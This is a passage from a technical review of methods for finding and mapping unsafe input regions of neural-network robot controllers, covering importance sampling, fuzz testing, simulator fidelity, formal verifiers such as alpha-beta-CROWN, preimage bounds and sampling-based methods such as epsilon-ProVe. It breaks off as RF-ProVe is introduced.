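Importance sampling estimates the failure rate. The engineer runs more simulations from starting situations that look dangerous, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling. A failure that starts from situation $\theta$ gets the weight $\mu_n(\theta)/\mu_p(\theta)$, where $\mu_n(\theta)$ is the probability density of $\theta$ in normal operation and $\mu_p(\theta)$ is its density in the test. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

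Suppose one starting situation in 1,000 leads to a crash, and all such situations lie in a suspect region that makes up 1 per cent of the total. The engineer draws half of the runs from the suspect region and half from everywhere. Situations in the suspect region then come up 50.5 times as often as normal, so 1,000 runs produce about 50 crashes instead of one. To correct for this, the engineer counts each as 1/50.5 of a crash. The estimate is still about one in 1,000, but with much less random error than if all the runs were drawn from everywhere.

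This depends on choosing the right region. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail if the test distribution does not cover the failures well. In the example, situations outside the suspect region come up half as often as in plain random testing, so a crash there is easier to miss.

Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

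$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the estimate, $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes, $N$ is the number of runs and $\alpha$ is the share of runs drawn from the suspect region. If no run fails, the first two terms are zero and the bound equals the third term. For 1,000 runs with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95 per cent confidence, that bound is 1.7 per cent, whereas 1,000 runs of ordinary testing without a failure give a bound of 0.3 per cent. Suspect-region sampling gives a tighter bound only with many more runs. In experiments on a car's adaptive cruise control, the gap between its bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary testing.

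### How well the searches do on learned controllers

Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with five fuzzers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, giving each method 12 hours per task. Fuzzers are programs that generate unusual test situations, mostly by altering earlier ones. The researchers counted a crash only if another, independently trained policy could handle the same situation. This rule excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes any situation that defeats both policies.

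On a simulated two-legged robot, random testing found 8,026 crashes, and only one fuzzer, MDPFuzz, found more, with 11,945. The slowest fuzzer found 97, because its calculations left time for only 7,413 tests, while random testing ran 444,764. Guiding the search helped more in the driving simulator CARLA, where each situation has 66 variables. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes there and random testing 157, though MDPFuzz's results varied widely between repetitions. MDPFuzz's crashes were also much alike, falling into two groups by behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six.

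The different methods reached crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. Each method probably missed many failures, because if each had found most of them, the methods would have found many of the same ones.

When each simulator run takes a lot of compute, a search can do better by first predicting which tests are worth running. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the log of the policy's own training, used it to predict how each candidate test would unfold, and ran only the 50 most promising candidates in the simulator. For a car-parking policy, the best version found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid, it found 21.5, compared with at most four for random testing. The best version used ten such models, each of which took between 20 minutes and an hour to train.

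They also reran logged situations with the finished policy. In the parking task, 71 situations that had caused failures during training, more than half of all recorded failures, no longer did, and 20 that had been harmless now caused failures. A map of unsafe states built from training collisions can therefore be out of date by the time training ends.

### When the simulator is wrong

All these results come from simulators, where a controller may fail less often than on the real machine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies for a four-legged robot that fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in simulators learned from data. In a physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The learned simulators had been trained on 10,000 rows of walking data that contained no falls. With one fall in 512 episodes, the usual statistics would have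 given an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the fall rate. DreamTest avoids this problem by using its learned model only to choose the tests and confirming every failure in the original simulator.

A simulator can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines episodes in which the physics engine flung objects away after they had overlapped. Limiting the speed of the flung object raised one robot policy's success rate above the reported 83.1 per cent. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares simulated and real success rates for large general-purpose robot policies. One policy stacked dishes in 34 per cent of simulated attempts and 100 per cent of real ones, while another served fruit in 20 per cent of simulated attempts and 4 per cent of real ones. Across policies, the two rates correlated strongly on every task, so the simulator was better at ranking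 policies than at measuring how often they fail.

### What the searches can do that region methods cannot

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that searching for a failure is easier than proving that there is none, requires fewer assumptions and scales better to realistic systems. A search runs the network without analysing it, and can use a simulator that can't be written as equations. The Particle World network has 484 weights and biases, while the CARLA policy that Kang and colleagues tested in runs of up to 200 steps has 1.5 million. Marzari and colleagues report in their survey that verification over many steps scales poorly, because the effort of modelling the system and the uncertainty both grow with the horizon.

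A simulated run includes momentum, delays and contact, so it can reveal that a drone flies too fast. It contains only sensor readings that the simulated world can produce.

### Why a list of failures is not a region

A safety filter must detect whether the robot's current input is dangerous, and that input will almost never exactly match a failure found by the search. How far a failure extends around a known point depends on the network. For the one-neuron controller, the point $(0.2, 0.7)$ has a margin $m$ of 0.1, and $m$ changes by at most the sum of the changes in the two inputs. Every input within 0.05 of the point in both coordinates therefore breaks the rule or lies exactly on its boundary. These inputs form a square of area 0.01, about 4 per cent of the unsafe region. With eight inputs, a box with sides of 0.1 fills one part in 100 million of the input space, and for a larger network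 the margin may change so quickly that the box that can be proved unsafe is much smaller.

If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, every state on the way to a recorded crash is unrecoverable for that policy, because running the policy again from that state leads to the same crash. But the recording does not show whether a different action would have prevented the crash, or at which step it became too late to prevent it. A safety filter needs this information to intervene in time.

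Engineers can fit a region to the failing points, but its boundary is only an estimate. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulator runs where success turns into failure, to map the whole boundary instead of finding the worst case. Dietrich and colleagues fit a statistical model to failing and safe starting states and enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, which may include safe states. Kang and colleagues train monitors on crashes to predict new ones, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy, even for crashes that a different fuzzer found. However, accuracy combines missed crashes with false alarms, and a filter that relies on the monitor can tolerate far fewer missed crashes than false alarms.

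Simulation and attack searches find scattered points, so finding regions with stated guarantees requires other methods. These either label whole boxes of inputs by sampling or prove statements about every input in a box. Regions can also be more useful than scattered points for training. On a simulated robot arm, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) obtained a verified safety certificate with enumerated regions but not with randomly sampled violations.

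## Mapping unsafe regions by formal verification

A verifier can show that a region contains an unsafe input (SAT) or prove that it contains none (UNSAT), because it analyses the network's weights instead of running the network on examples. An attack can find an unsafe input but can't prove that a region has none. An engineer can map the unsafe regions by running the verifier on many small regions and recording the results.

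The one-neuron controller is a good test case because its unsafe region is known exactly. The region fills 22.5 per cent of the input square. The controller's step length is $s(x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.1$, and an input is unsafe when the margin $m = s(x_2) - x_1$ is positive.

### Solving for a counterexample

A constraint solver turns the network and the rule into a list of equations and inequalities and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Most of these constraints are linear, and a computer can solve those quickly, but each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Either its input is at most zero and it outputs zero (the neuron is "off"), or its input is at least zero and it passes the input on unchanged ("on"). The solver tries one case, checks whether the remaining constraints can still hold, and goes back to the other case if they cannot. Marabou, the solver that Corsi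 and colleagues use in their shielding pipeline, works this way. Marzari and colleagues class it as sound and complete in their survey.

Suppose the engineer asks about the right half of the square, where $x_1$ is at least 0.5. If the neuron is off, the step is 0.1, which cannot exceed a free distance of at least 0.5. If it is on, the step is $x_2 - 0.4$. At $(0.5, 0.95)$ the step is 0.55, so the solver returns SAT with that input or a similar one. If the engineer also requires $x_2$ to be at most 0.5, only the "off" case remains and the solver returns UNSAT.

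Mixed-integer programming represents the same choice by a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $r$ obeys

$$r \ge 0,\qquad r \ge z,\qquad r \le u\,a,\qquad r \le z - \ell\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $r$ to be zero, and setting $a = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. The solver can then maximise the margin, which shows whether the policy breaks the rule and by how much. Over the full square, the maximum is 0.6, reached when the obstacle is at distance 0 and the goal is at distance 1.

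In the worst case, both methods have to check every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. The Particle World policies have 32 hidden neurons, so there are up to $2^{32}$ combinations, about four billion. Solvers rule out most of them early, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of parallel computing on graphics processors.

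### Bounding a whole box at once

Bound propagation computes a range that contains the network's output for every input in a box. If the whole range is on the safe side, so is every input. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For the full square, it works as follows:

1. Since $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, $x_2 - 0.5$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 0.5.
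3. Adding 0.1 gives a step length between 0.1 and 0.6.
4. Subtracting $x_1$, which is between 0 and 1, gives a margin between −0.9 and 0.6.

This range includes both safe and unsafe values, so it is inconclusive.

Intervals also lose track of which values occur together. Suppose one neuron computes $x_2$, another computes $x_2 - 0.1$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.9 to 1.1. Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping formulas in terms of the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with one straight line that lies below it and another that lies above it:

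$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

These lines are only necessary when the range of $z$ includes both negative and positive values. Otherwise the neuron is always off or always on, and its formula is exact. The method starts at the output and works backwards through the layers, substituting the upper or the lower line depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until only inputs remain. For the one-neuron controller, the upper line is $0.5\,x_2$, so

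$$m \le 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1 - x_1 .$$

The largest value of this bound in the square is still 0.6, so the verdict does not change. But the formula also gives a bound at each point in the square, which the preimage methods described below use.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. It first runs a gradient attack to search for a counterexample. If the attack finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole box, tuning the slopes $\alpha$ to make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box and bounds the pieces. Splitting helps because the lines fit a ReLU more closely over a shorter range, and because more neurons are always on or always off in a smaller box. A GPU can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown".

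How quickly this succeeds depends on where the verifier cuts. It can halve the longest side, or the side whose length times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. Under the second rule, the verifier for the one-neuron controller halves $x_1$, whose coefficient is 1, rather than $x_2$, whose coefficient is 0.5. Cutting $x_2$ at 0.5 would be better, because the neuron is always off below that cut and always on above it. Li, Zhong and colleagues usually prefer the second rule to the first but note that it does not always help.

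α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as search regions, so an engineer cannot directly restrict the search to the geometrically possible inputs of Particle World, which do not form a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues deal with similar cases by moving the restriction into the rule. The verifier then has to prove for the whole box that each input is either impossible or safe.

### From a verdict to a map

Splitting the square into quadrants is enough to prove one of them safe. In the quadrant where $x_1$ is at least 0.5 and $x_2$ is at most 0.5, the neuron is off, the step is 0.1, and the margin is between −0.9 and −0.4, so every input there is safe. The other three quadrants contain both safe and unsafe inputs.

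For a quadrant that contains an unsafe input, SAT does not reveal how much of it is unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, solve this by asking a second question with the rule reversed:

1. Ask whether the box contains an unsafe input. If not, label it safe.
2. If it does, ask whether it also contains a safe input. If not, label it unsafe.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and repeat the procedure for each half.

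Any sound and complete verifier can answer these questions. Interval bounds are enough for the one-neuron controller because each input appears only once in the margin, which makes the computed range exact. The following table shows the results of splitting every undecided box into four in each round.

| Rounds | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Undecided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
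| 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 3 |
| 2 | 56.3% | 6.3% | 37.5% | 6 |
| 3 | 71.9% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 12 |
| 4 | 73.4% | 17.2% | 9.4% | 24 |
| 8 | 77.2% | 22.2% | 0.6% | 384 |

Each round after the first halves the undecided area but never eliminates it. Where $x_2$ is above 0.5, the edge of the unsafe region is diagonal, and every box it crosses contains both safe and unsafe inputs. The edge at $x_1 = 0.1$ is vertical, so a single cut there would settle the lower half of the square, but repeated halving never lands exactly on 0.1. The procedure therefore must stop at a minimum box size and leave a thin band undecided.

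A safety filter can treat this band as unsafe. If the filter runs everywhere except in the boxes proved safe, it covers 28.1 per cent of the square after three rounds, while only 22.5 per cent is actually unsafe. It runs more often than necessary but misses no unsafe input.

The computation needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. In two dimensions, the boundary is a line, and the number of boxes along it doubles when their width halves. With eight inputs, the boundary has seven dimensions, so halving the width can multiply the number of boxes by $2^7 = 128$. If the boundary slants in all eight directions, roughly $16^7$ boxes of width 1/16, or about 270 million, would remain undecided.

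### What NP-completeness implies

Even a single verdict can take a long time to compute. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem a verifier solves is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast algorithm for any of them could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

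*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why verification is difficult. Its networks encode logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Suppose a puzzle requires that "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(B - A - C)$ outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Additional neurons give nonzero outputs when a variable is strictly between 0 and 1. All these outputs can be zero at once only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

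The theorem describes the worst case and does not predict how long it will take to verify a particular controller. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94 per cent) within their time limits. Some of the questions were about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and had a limit of about two minutes each. When researchers first tried to verify those networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The chance of verifying a new controller may be lower than 94 per cent, because participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main part and can tune their tools for them.

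*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that small networks can still be hard to verify. Another competition benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same outputs but fewer neurons are always on or always off, which makes them harder to verify. The difficulty thus depends on how a network computes its output as well as on what it computes. Engineers can make a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

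### Counting unsafe inputs

A map also gives the total size of the unsafe region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues call the unsafe share of the searched inputs the violation rate. They make the inputs countable by assuming that each has a limited number of decimal places. With two decimal places, the one-neuron controller has $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ possible inputs, of which 2,285 are unsafe, so the violation rate is 22.4 per cent. This is close to the exact area of 22.5 per cent.

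Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which makes it among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Their proof matches each solution of a logic puzzle to exactly one unsafe input, so a fast way to count unsafe inputs would also count the puzzle's solutions. Listing all the unsafe regions is at least as hard, because adding up their sizes gives the count. In *Enumerating Safe Regions*, they also show that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true count unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm (P = NP). Such an answer would be zero exactly when there are no unsafe inputs, so it would also settle the verifier's original question of whether any exist.

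Exact counting is also slow in practice. For random networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, it took more than three hours. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

The theorem does not rule out randomised estimates. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose a method called CountingProVe. It samples unsafe inputs and cuts the box at their median along one dimension, so that each side contains about half of them. It then keeps one side at random and repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After $s$ cuts, it multiplies the unsafe volume in that box by $2^s$ to estimate the total.

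This works because every unsafe input has a probability of $2^{-s}$ of being in the final box, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are badly placed. A single estimate can still be far too high, so CountingProVe reduces each one slightly, multiplying it by $2^{-\beta}$, and takes the lowest of $t$ independent runs. The probability that a reduced estimate exceeds the true value is less than $2^{-\beta}$, so the lowest is a lower bound with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe share.

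With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, each bound on the violation rate holds with at least 99.2 per cent confidence, and both hold together with at least 98.4 per cent. One ACAS Xu property forbids the network from rating "clear of conflict" highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 45 networks, 34 violate this property. For one of them, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. Such bounds are enough to compare networks, but they do not show which inputs are unsafe.

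### Preimages

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it, so the preimage of the unsafe outputs is the unsafe region. Preimage methods can describe this region with boxes or with polytopes, which fit a slanted boundary better because their flat sides can be at any angle. A method may guarantee that the region $R$ it returns equals the true preimage $\Gamma$, contains it, or lies inside it.

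An **exact preimage** method finds the unsafe region exactly ($R = \Gamma$) by listing every combination of on and off ReLUs that can occur. For each combination, the network is a linear formula and the unsafe inputs form a polytope. The one-neuron controller has two combinations. When the neuron is off, the unsafe inputs form a rectangle with $x_1 < 0.1$ and an area of 0.05. When it is on, they form a trapezoid with $x_1 < x_2 - 0.4$ and an area of 0.175. Together they match the unsafe region exactly, which no finite set of boxes can do. Matoba and Fleuret published a method of this kind in 2020, and NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can also construct the complete set of counterexamples. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations.

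**Over-approximation** ($\Gamma \subseteq R$). The method INVPROP, from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha and colleagues, 2023), returns a region that contains every input with the chosen outputs. It does this by using the condition on the output to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. Suppose the engineer wants to enclose all unsafe inputs of the one-neuron controller with $x_1$ at least 0.3:

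1. The linear bound is $m \le 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1 - x_1$. An unsafe input needs a positive margin, so $x_2$ must be above 0.4.
2. For these inputs, the neuron's input $x_2 - 0.5$ is between −0.1 and 0.5. This shorter range gives a tighter upper line, $\tfrac{5}{6}(x_2 - 0.4)$, and with it $x_2$ must be above 0.64.
3. The neuron is now always on, so no approximation remains. The step is exactly $x_2 - 0.4$, and $x_2$ must be above 0.7.

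This is the tightest possible limit, and the verifier found it without splitting. Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best for enclosing boxes when there are many inputs. Tightening every layer this way takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth, while the time for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. Kotha and colleagues suggest saving time by applying the output condition only to layers near the output.

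An **under-approximation** ($R \subseteq \Gamma$) contains only inputs that have the chosen outputs. PREMAP, which Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska introduced in 2024 and Zhang and colleagues developed further in 2025, builds one from polytopes that it derives from the linear bounds. For the one-neuron controller, every input with $x_1 \ge 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1$ is safe, because the upper bound on its margin is not positive. These inputs have an area of 0.65, so a single pass covers 84 per cent of the safe region.

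The method uses the lower line instead to find a region that is certainly unsafe, and the line's slope $\alpha$ affects how much of the unsafe region this covers. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the strip $x_1 < 0.1$, which covers 44 per cent of the unsafe region, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the triangle $x_1 < x_2 - 0.4$, which covers 80 per cent. If coverage is too low, the method splits the problem and repeats the calculation on each part. In this example, a single cut at $x_2 = 0.5$ makes both the safe and the unsafe region exact.

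*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) explains that, although the polytopes come with a proof, these methods have no theoretical bound on coverage and estimate it by sampling while they run. If 1,000 random inputs are used to measure the controller's unsafe region, the measured area has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the triangle's coverage of 80 per cent could easily come out as 76 or 85 per cent. The sample would probably contain no points from an unsafe region that fills a millionth of the input space.

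How an engineer can use a computed region depends on whether it under-approximates or over-approximates the true region. The engineer can leave the safety filter off inside an under-approximation of the safe region or outside an over-approximation of the unsafe region. An under-approximation of the unsafe region can supply examples for retraining, but it gives no assurance about the inputs outside it.

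### Weighting the map by probability

All of these measures weight every part of the input space equally, although a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, weight each box by the probability that the input falls inside it. They assume normally distributed input variables, so if the variables are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one simple term per variable. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound.

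Suppose the one-neuron controller's obstacle distance has a mean of 0.7, its goal distance has a mean of 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The quadrant proved safe after the first round of splitting covers only a quarter of the square, but it contains the input with probability 0.952. One round therefore proves that the controller obeys the one-step rule with probability at least 0.95.

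At each step, the method works on the undecided box with the highest probability. It samples points there, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the safety boundary, and fits a decision tree that separates the safe points from the unsafe ones. The tree's cuts divide the box into smaller ones, and bound propagation then tries to prove each one safe or unsafe. For the one-neuron controller, a tree would probably soon make a cut close to $x_1 = 0.1$, a value that repeated halving approaches only slowly. The random points only influence where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample may slow the method but cannot make its bounds wrong.

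On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the two bounds was between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points, and each network took less than seven minutes. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. The search there ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001, so in the worst case more than 600 small boxes remained undecided. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still limited because the number of boxes grows with dimension. The result also depends on the assumed distribution.

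### Present limits

The annual neural network verification competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight participating teams, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. An AI coding assistant wrote the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 questions in the main part of the competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

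When mapping a controller's unsafe regions, the number of inputs and the width of the region probably matter more than the number of parameters. The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but it classifies images, and the verifier only has to search small changes to a given picture. Its size is therefore little evidence of how large a controller can be mapped. The benchmark that requires proofs over a control system's whole state space uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. ACAS Xu has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

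A verifier can run out of time even when checking only small changes to an image. One of the benchmark's designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to resist such changes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5 per cent timed out, and the rate for one network was 14 per cent.

Networks with activation functions other than ReLU are easier to verify than they used to be. α,β-CROWN can bound tanh, sigmoid, GELU and trigonometric functions, though some other tools, such as Bright, still support only ReLU. Exact preimage methods, however, depend on each ReLU neuron being either on or off. Tanh neurons don't switch this way, so the unsafe region of a tanh network generally has curved edges that no finite set of polytopes can match exactly.

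A sound method can still give a wrong answer if its program contains a bug. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can depend on how the computer runs the network. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule, for example that the robot's step is always shorter than the free distance by a small margin.

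## Enumerating regions by sampling

An exact map made of boxes leaves an undecided band along every slanted boundary, and narrowing the band takes more and more boxes. Sampling methods avoid this by testing each box at random points instead of proving that all its inputs have the same label. They accept a box if every tested point gets the same label, so a small part of the box may be mislabeled. The possible size of that part depends on the number of points.

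### How many points a box needs

Suppose a share $p$ of a box is safe. If an engineer draws $n$ independent random points from the box, all of them are safe with probability $p^n$. When $p$ is below the required purity $R$, this probability is less than $R^n$. A box that is not pure enough therefore passes the test with probability at most $\delta$ if

$$R^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln R}.$$

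For $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the two logarithms are about −6.908 and −0.00501, so $n$ must be at least 1,379. If 1,379 random points in the box are all safe, the engineer can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of the box is safe. The same rule works for boxes labelled unsafe.

This is the zero-failure bound for test runs, applied to points in a box. It follows from a 1942 result on tolerance limits by the statistician S. S. Wilks, which gives the confidence that a given share of all future values will be no smaller than the smallest value in a random sample. The result does not depend on how the values are distributed, so it holds for any neural network. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019), Wilks' result has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits the existing regulations.

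A well-known version of the rule uses 59 points, which give 95 per cent confidence in a purity of 95 per cent. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) applies it to an imaginary device with 2,500 possible states, of which about one in 100 clearly exceeds a safety limit. A random sample of 59 states has a 55 per cent chance of including none of these. The rule is still correct, because it allows up to 5 per cent of the states to be worse than anything in the sample. With 459 points, enough for 99 per cent confidence in 99 per cent purity, the chance of missing all the states that clearly exceed the limit falls to 1 per cent.

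Sampling can similarly miss unsafe inputs of the one-neuron controller. In the upper-right quadrant of its input square, where both distances are at least 0.5, the unsafe inputs form a triangle with an area of 0.005, which is 2 per cent of the quadrant. A test with 100 random points misses the triangle with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent, and then labels the whole quadrant safe. With 1,379 points, the probability is less than one in a trillion. But a box that is only 0.1 per cent unsafe still passes the 1,379-point test one time in four.

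The required number of points does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. It grows slowly with the confidence and quickly with the purity. Lowering $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises it from 1,379 to 4,594, whereas cutting the permitted impurity from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent raises it to about 13,800. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern for a wider class of sampling guarantees in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, and warn that such guarantees cannot exclude rare violations, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

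A map has many boxes, and each test adds to the total risk of error. To keep that risk at 0.001 over 10,000 tests, each test can have an error probability of only about one in ten million, which requires 3,216 points per box.

### ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues built a mapping method on this rule in *Enumerating Safe Regions*. The method, ε-ProVe, first adds a final node to the network, so that a single output is negative when the input is unsafe and zero or positive when it is safe. It then works as follows:

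1. Take a box from the list of unexamined boxes. At the start, the list contains only the whole region to search.
2. Draw 3,500 random points from the box and run the network on each.
3. If the smallest output is zero or positive, label the box safe.
4. If the largest output is negative, label the box unsafe.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in two and add both parts to the list.

A box that still contains both kinds of point after 18 cuts stays unlabelled.

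The range between the smallest and largest sampled outputs always lies inside the true range, so ε-ProVe may accept a box that is not quite safe, whereas bound propagation overestimates the range and may fail to recognise a safe box. However, ε-ProVe only runs the network, which takes far less computation than analysing it.

Marzari and colleagues also used the sample to choose where to cut each box. They tried five rules and got the best results by cutting where a line best separates the safe points from the unsafe ones. On one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Cutting a randomly chosen side at the median of the safe points produced 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes.

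For the one-neuron controller, the better rule soon cuts near the vertical edge at $x_1 = 0.1$. In the lower half of the square, 3,500 points lie about 0.0003 apart in the $x_1$ direction, so the cut falls roughly that close to the edge. One of the two boxes therefore contains a sliver with the wrong label. A new sample of 3,500 points has about one point in the sliver on average, so there is a fair chance that it misses the sliver and the box passes. Sampling methods thus remove much of the undecided band by accepting boxes that extend slightly across the boundary.

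ε-ProVe calculates its overall confidence from the number of boxes it returns, but it should use the number it tests. If it tested a million boxes that were all slightly too impure, a few might pass by luck, and every box it returned would be wrong. The correction is minor. With 3,500 points per box, the overall confidence of 99.9 per cent holds for up to about 41,600 tests. If every box went through all 18 cuts, there would be about 524,000 tests, and the confidence would still be 98.7 per cent.

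### The results of 2024

Marzari and colleagues compared ε-ProVe with an exact count on small networks and with a million random points on larger ones. Every box had to be 99.5 per cent pure. The following table shows some of the results.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share of region in safe boxes | Time | Reference safe share | Time for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
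| Small network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
| Small network 3 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 0.3 s | 31.72% (exact) | 210 min |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% (sampled) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |

On the first network, ε-ProVe was about 35,000 times as fast as the exact count and found more than 99 per cent of the safe area. The comparison favors ε-ProVe somewhat, because the exact method makes no errors and calls a complete verifier on every box. Sampling a million random points estimates the safe share in about half a second, with a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points, but does not show where the safe area is. Producing boxes took between about 45 and nearly 200 times as long on the larger networks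 in the table.

Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes for the third small network. It found no unsafe inputs in 250 of them, and unsafe shares of 0.031 and 0.049 per cent in the other two. The guarantee allows up to 0.5 per cent. An unsafe share of 0.03 per cent is about one input in 3,500, and a test with 3,500 points cannot reliably detect anything smaller.

The purity guarantee is weak when failures are rare. About 0.75 per cent of the inputs searched for ACAS Xu 2.1 are unsafe. The safe boxes cover 97.47 per cent of the region, and the 99.5 per cent purity guarantee allows 0.5 per cent of their volume to be unsafe, which would be almost two thirds of all the unsafe inputs. For another of the aircraft networks, 99.7 per cent of the region is safe, so a single box around the whole region would satisfy the guarantee while containing every unsafe input.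 ε-ProVe did not return that box, and was very unlikely to, because the chance that all 3,500 sampled points would be safe was about three in 100,000. That protection comes from the number of points and is not reflected in the stated purity.

ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe for some networks. Marzari and colleagues confirmed two of these verdicts with VeriNet, a formal verifier. Without that check, 3,500 safe points would show with 99.9 per cent confidence only that less than 0.2 per cent of the region was unsafe.

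### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe builds its map by repeatedly cutting one region, so its boxes never overlap. This can produce a very large number of boxes, 4,929 in one later test on a formation-flying task, before the computer ran into memory problems. In late 2025, Marzari and colleagues proposed a method called RF-ProVe in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It looks for fewer and larger boxes, which may overlap.

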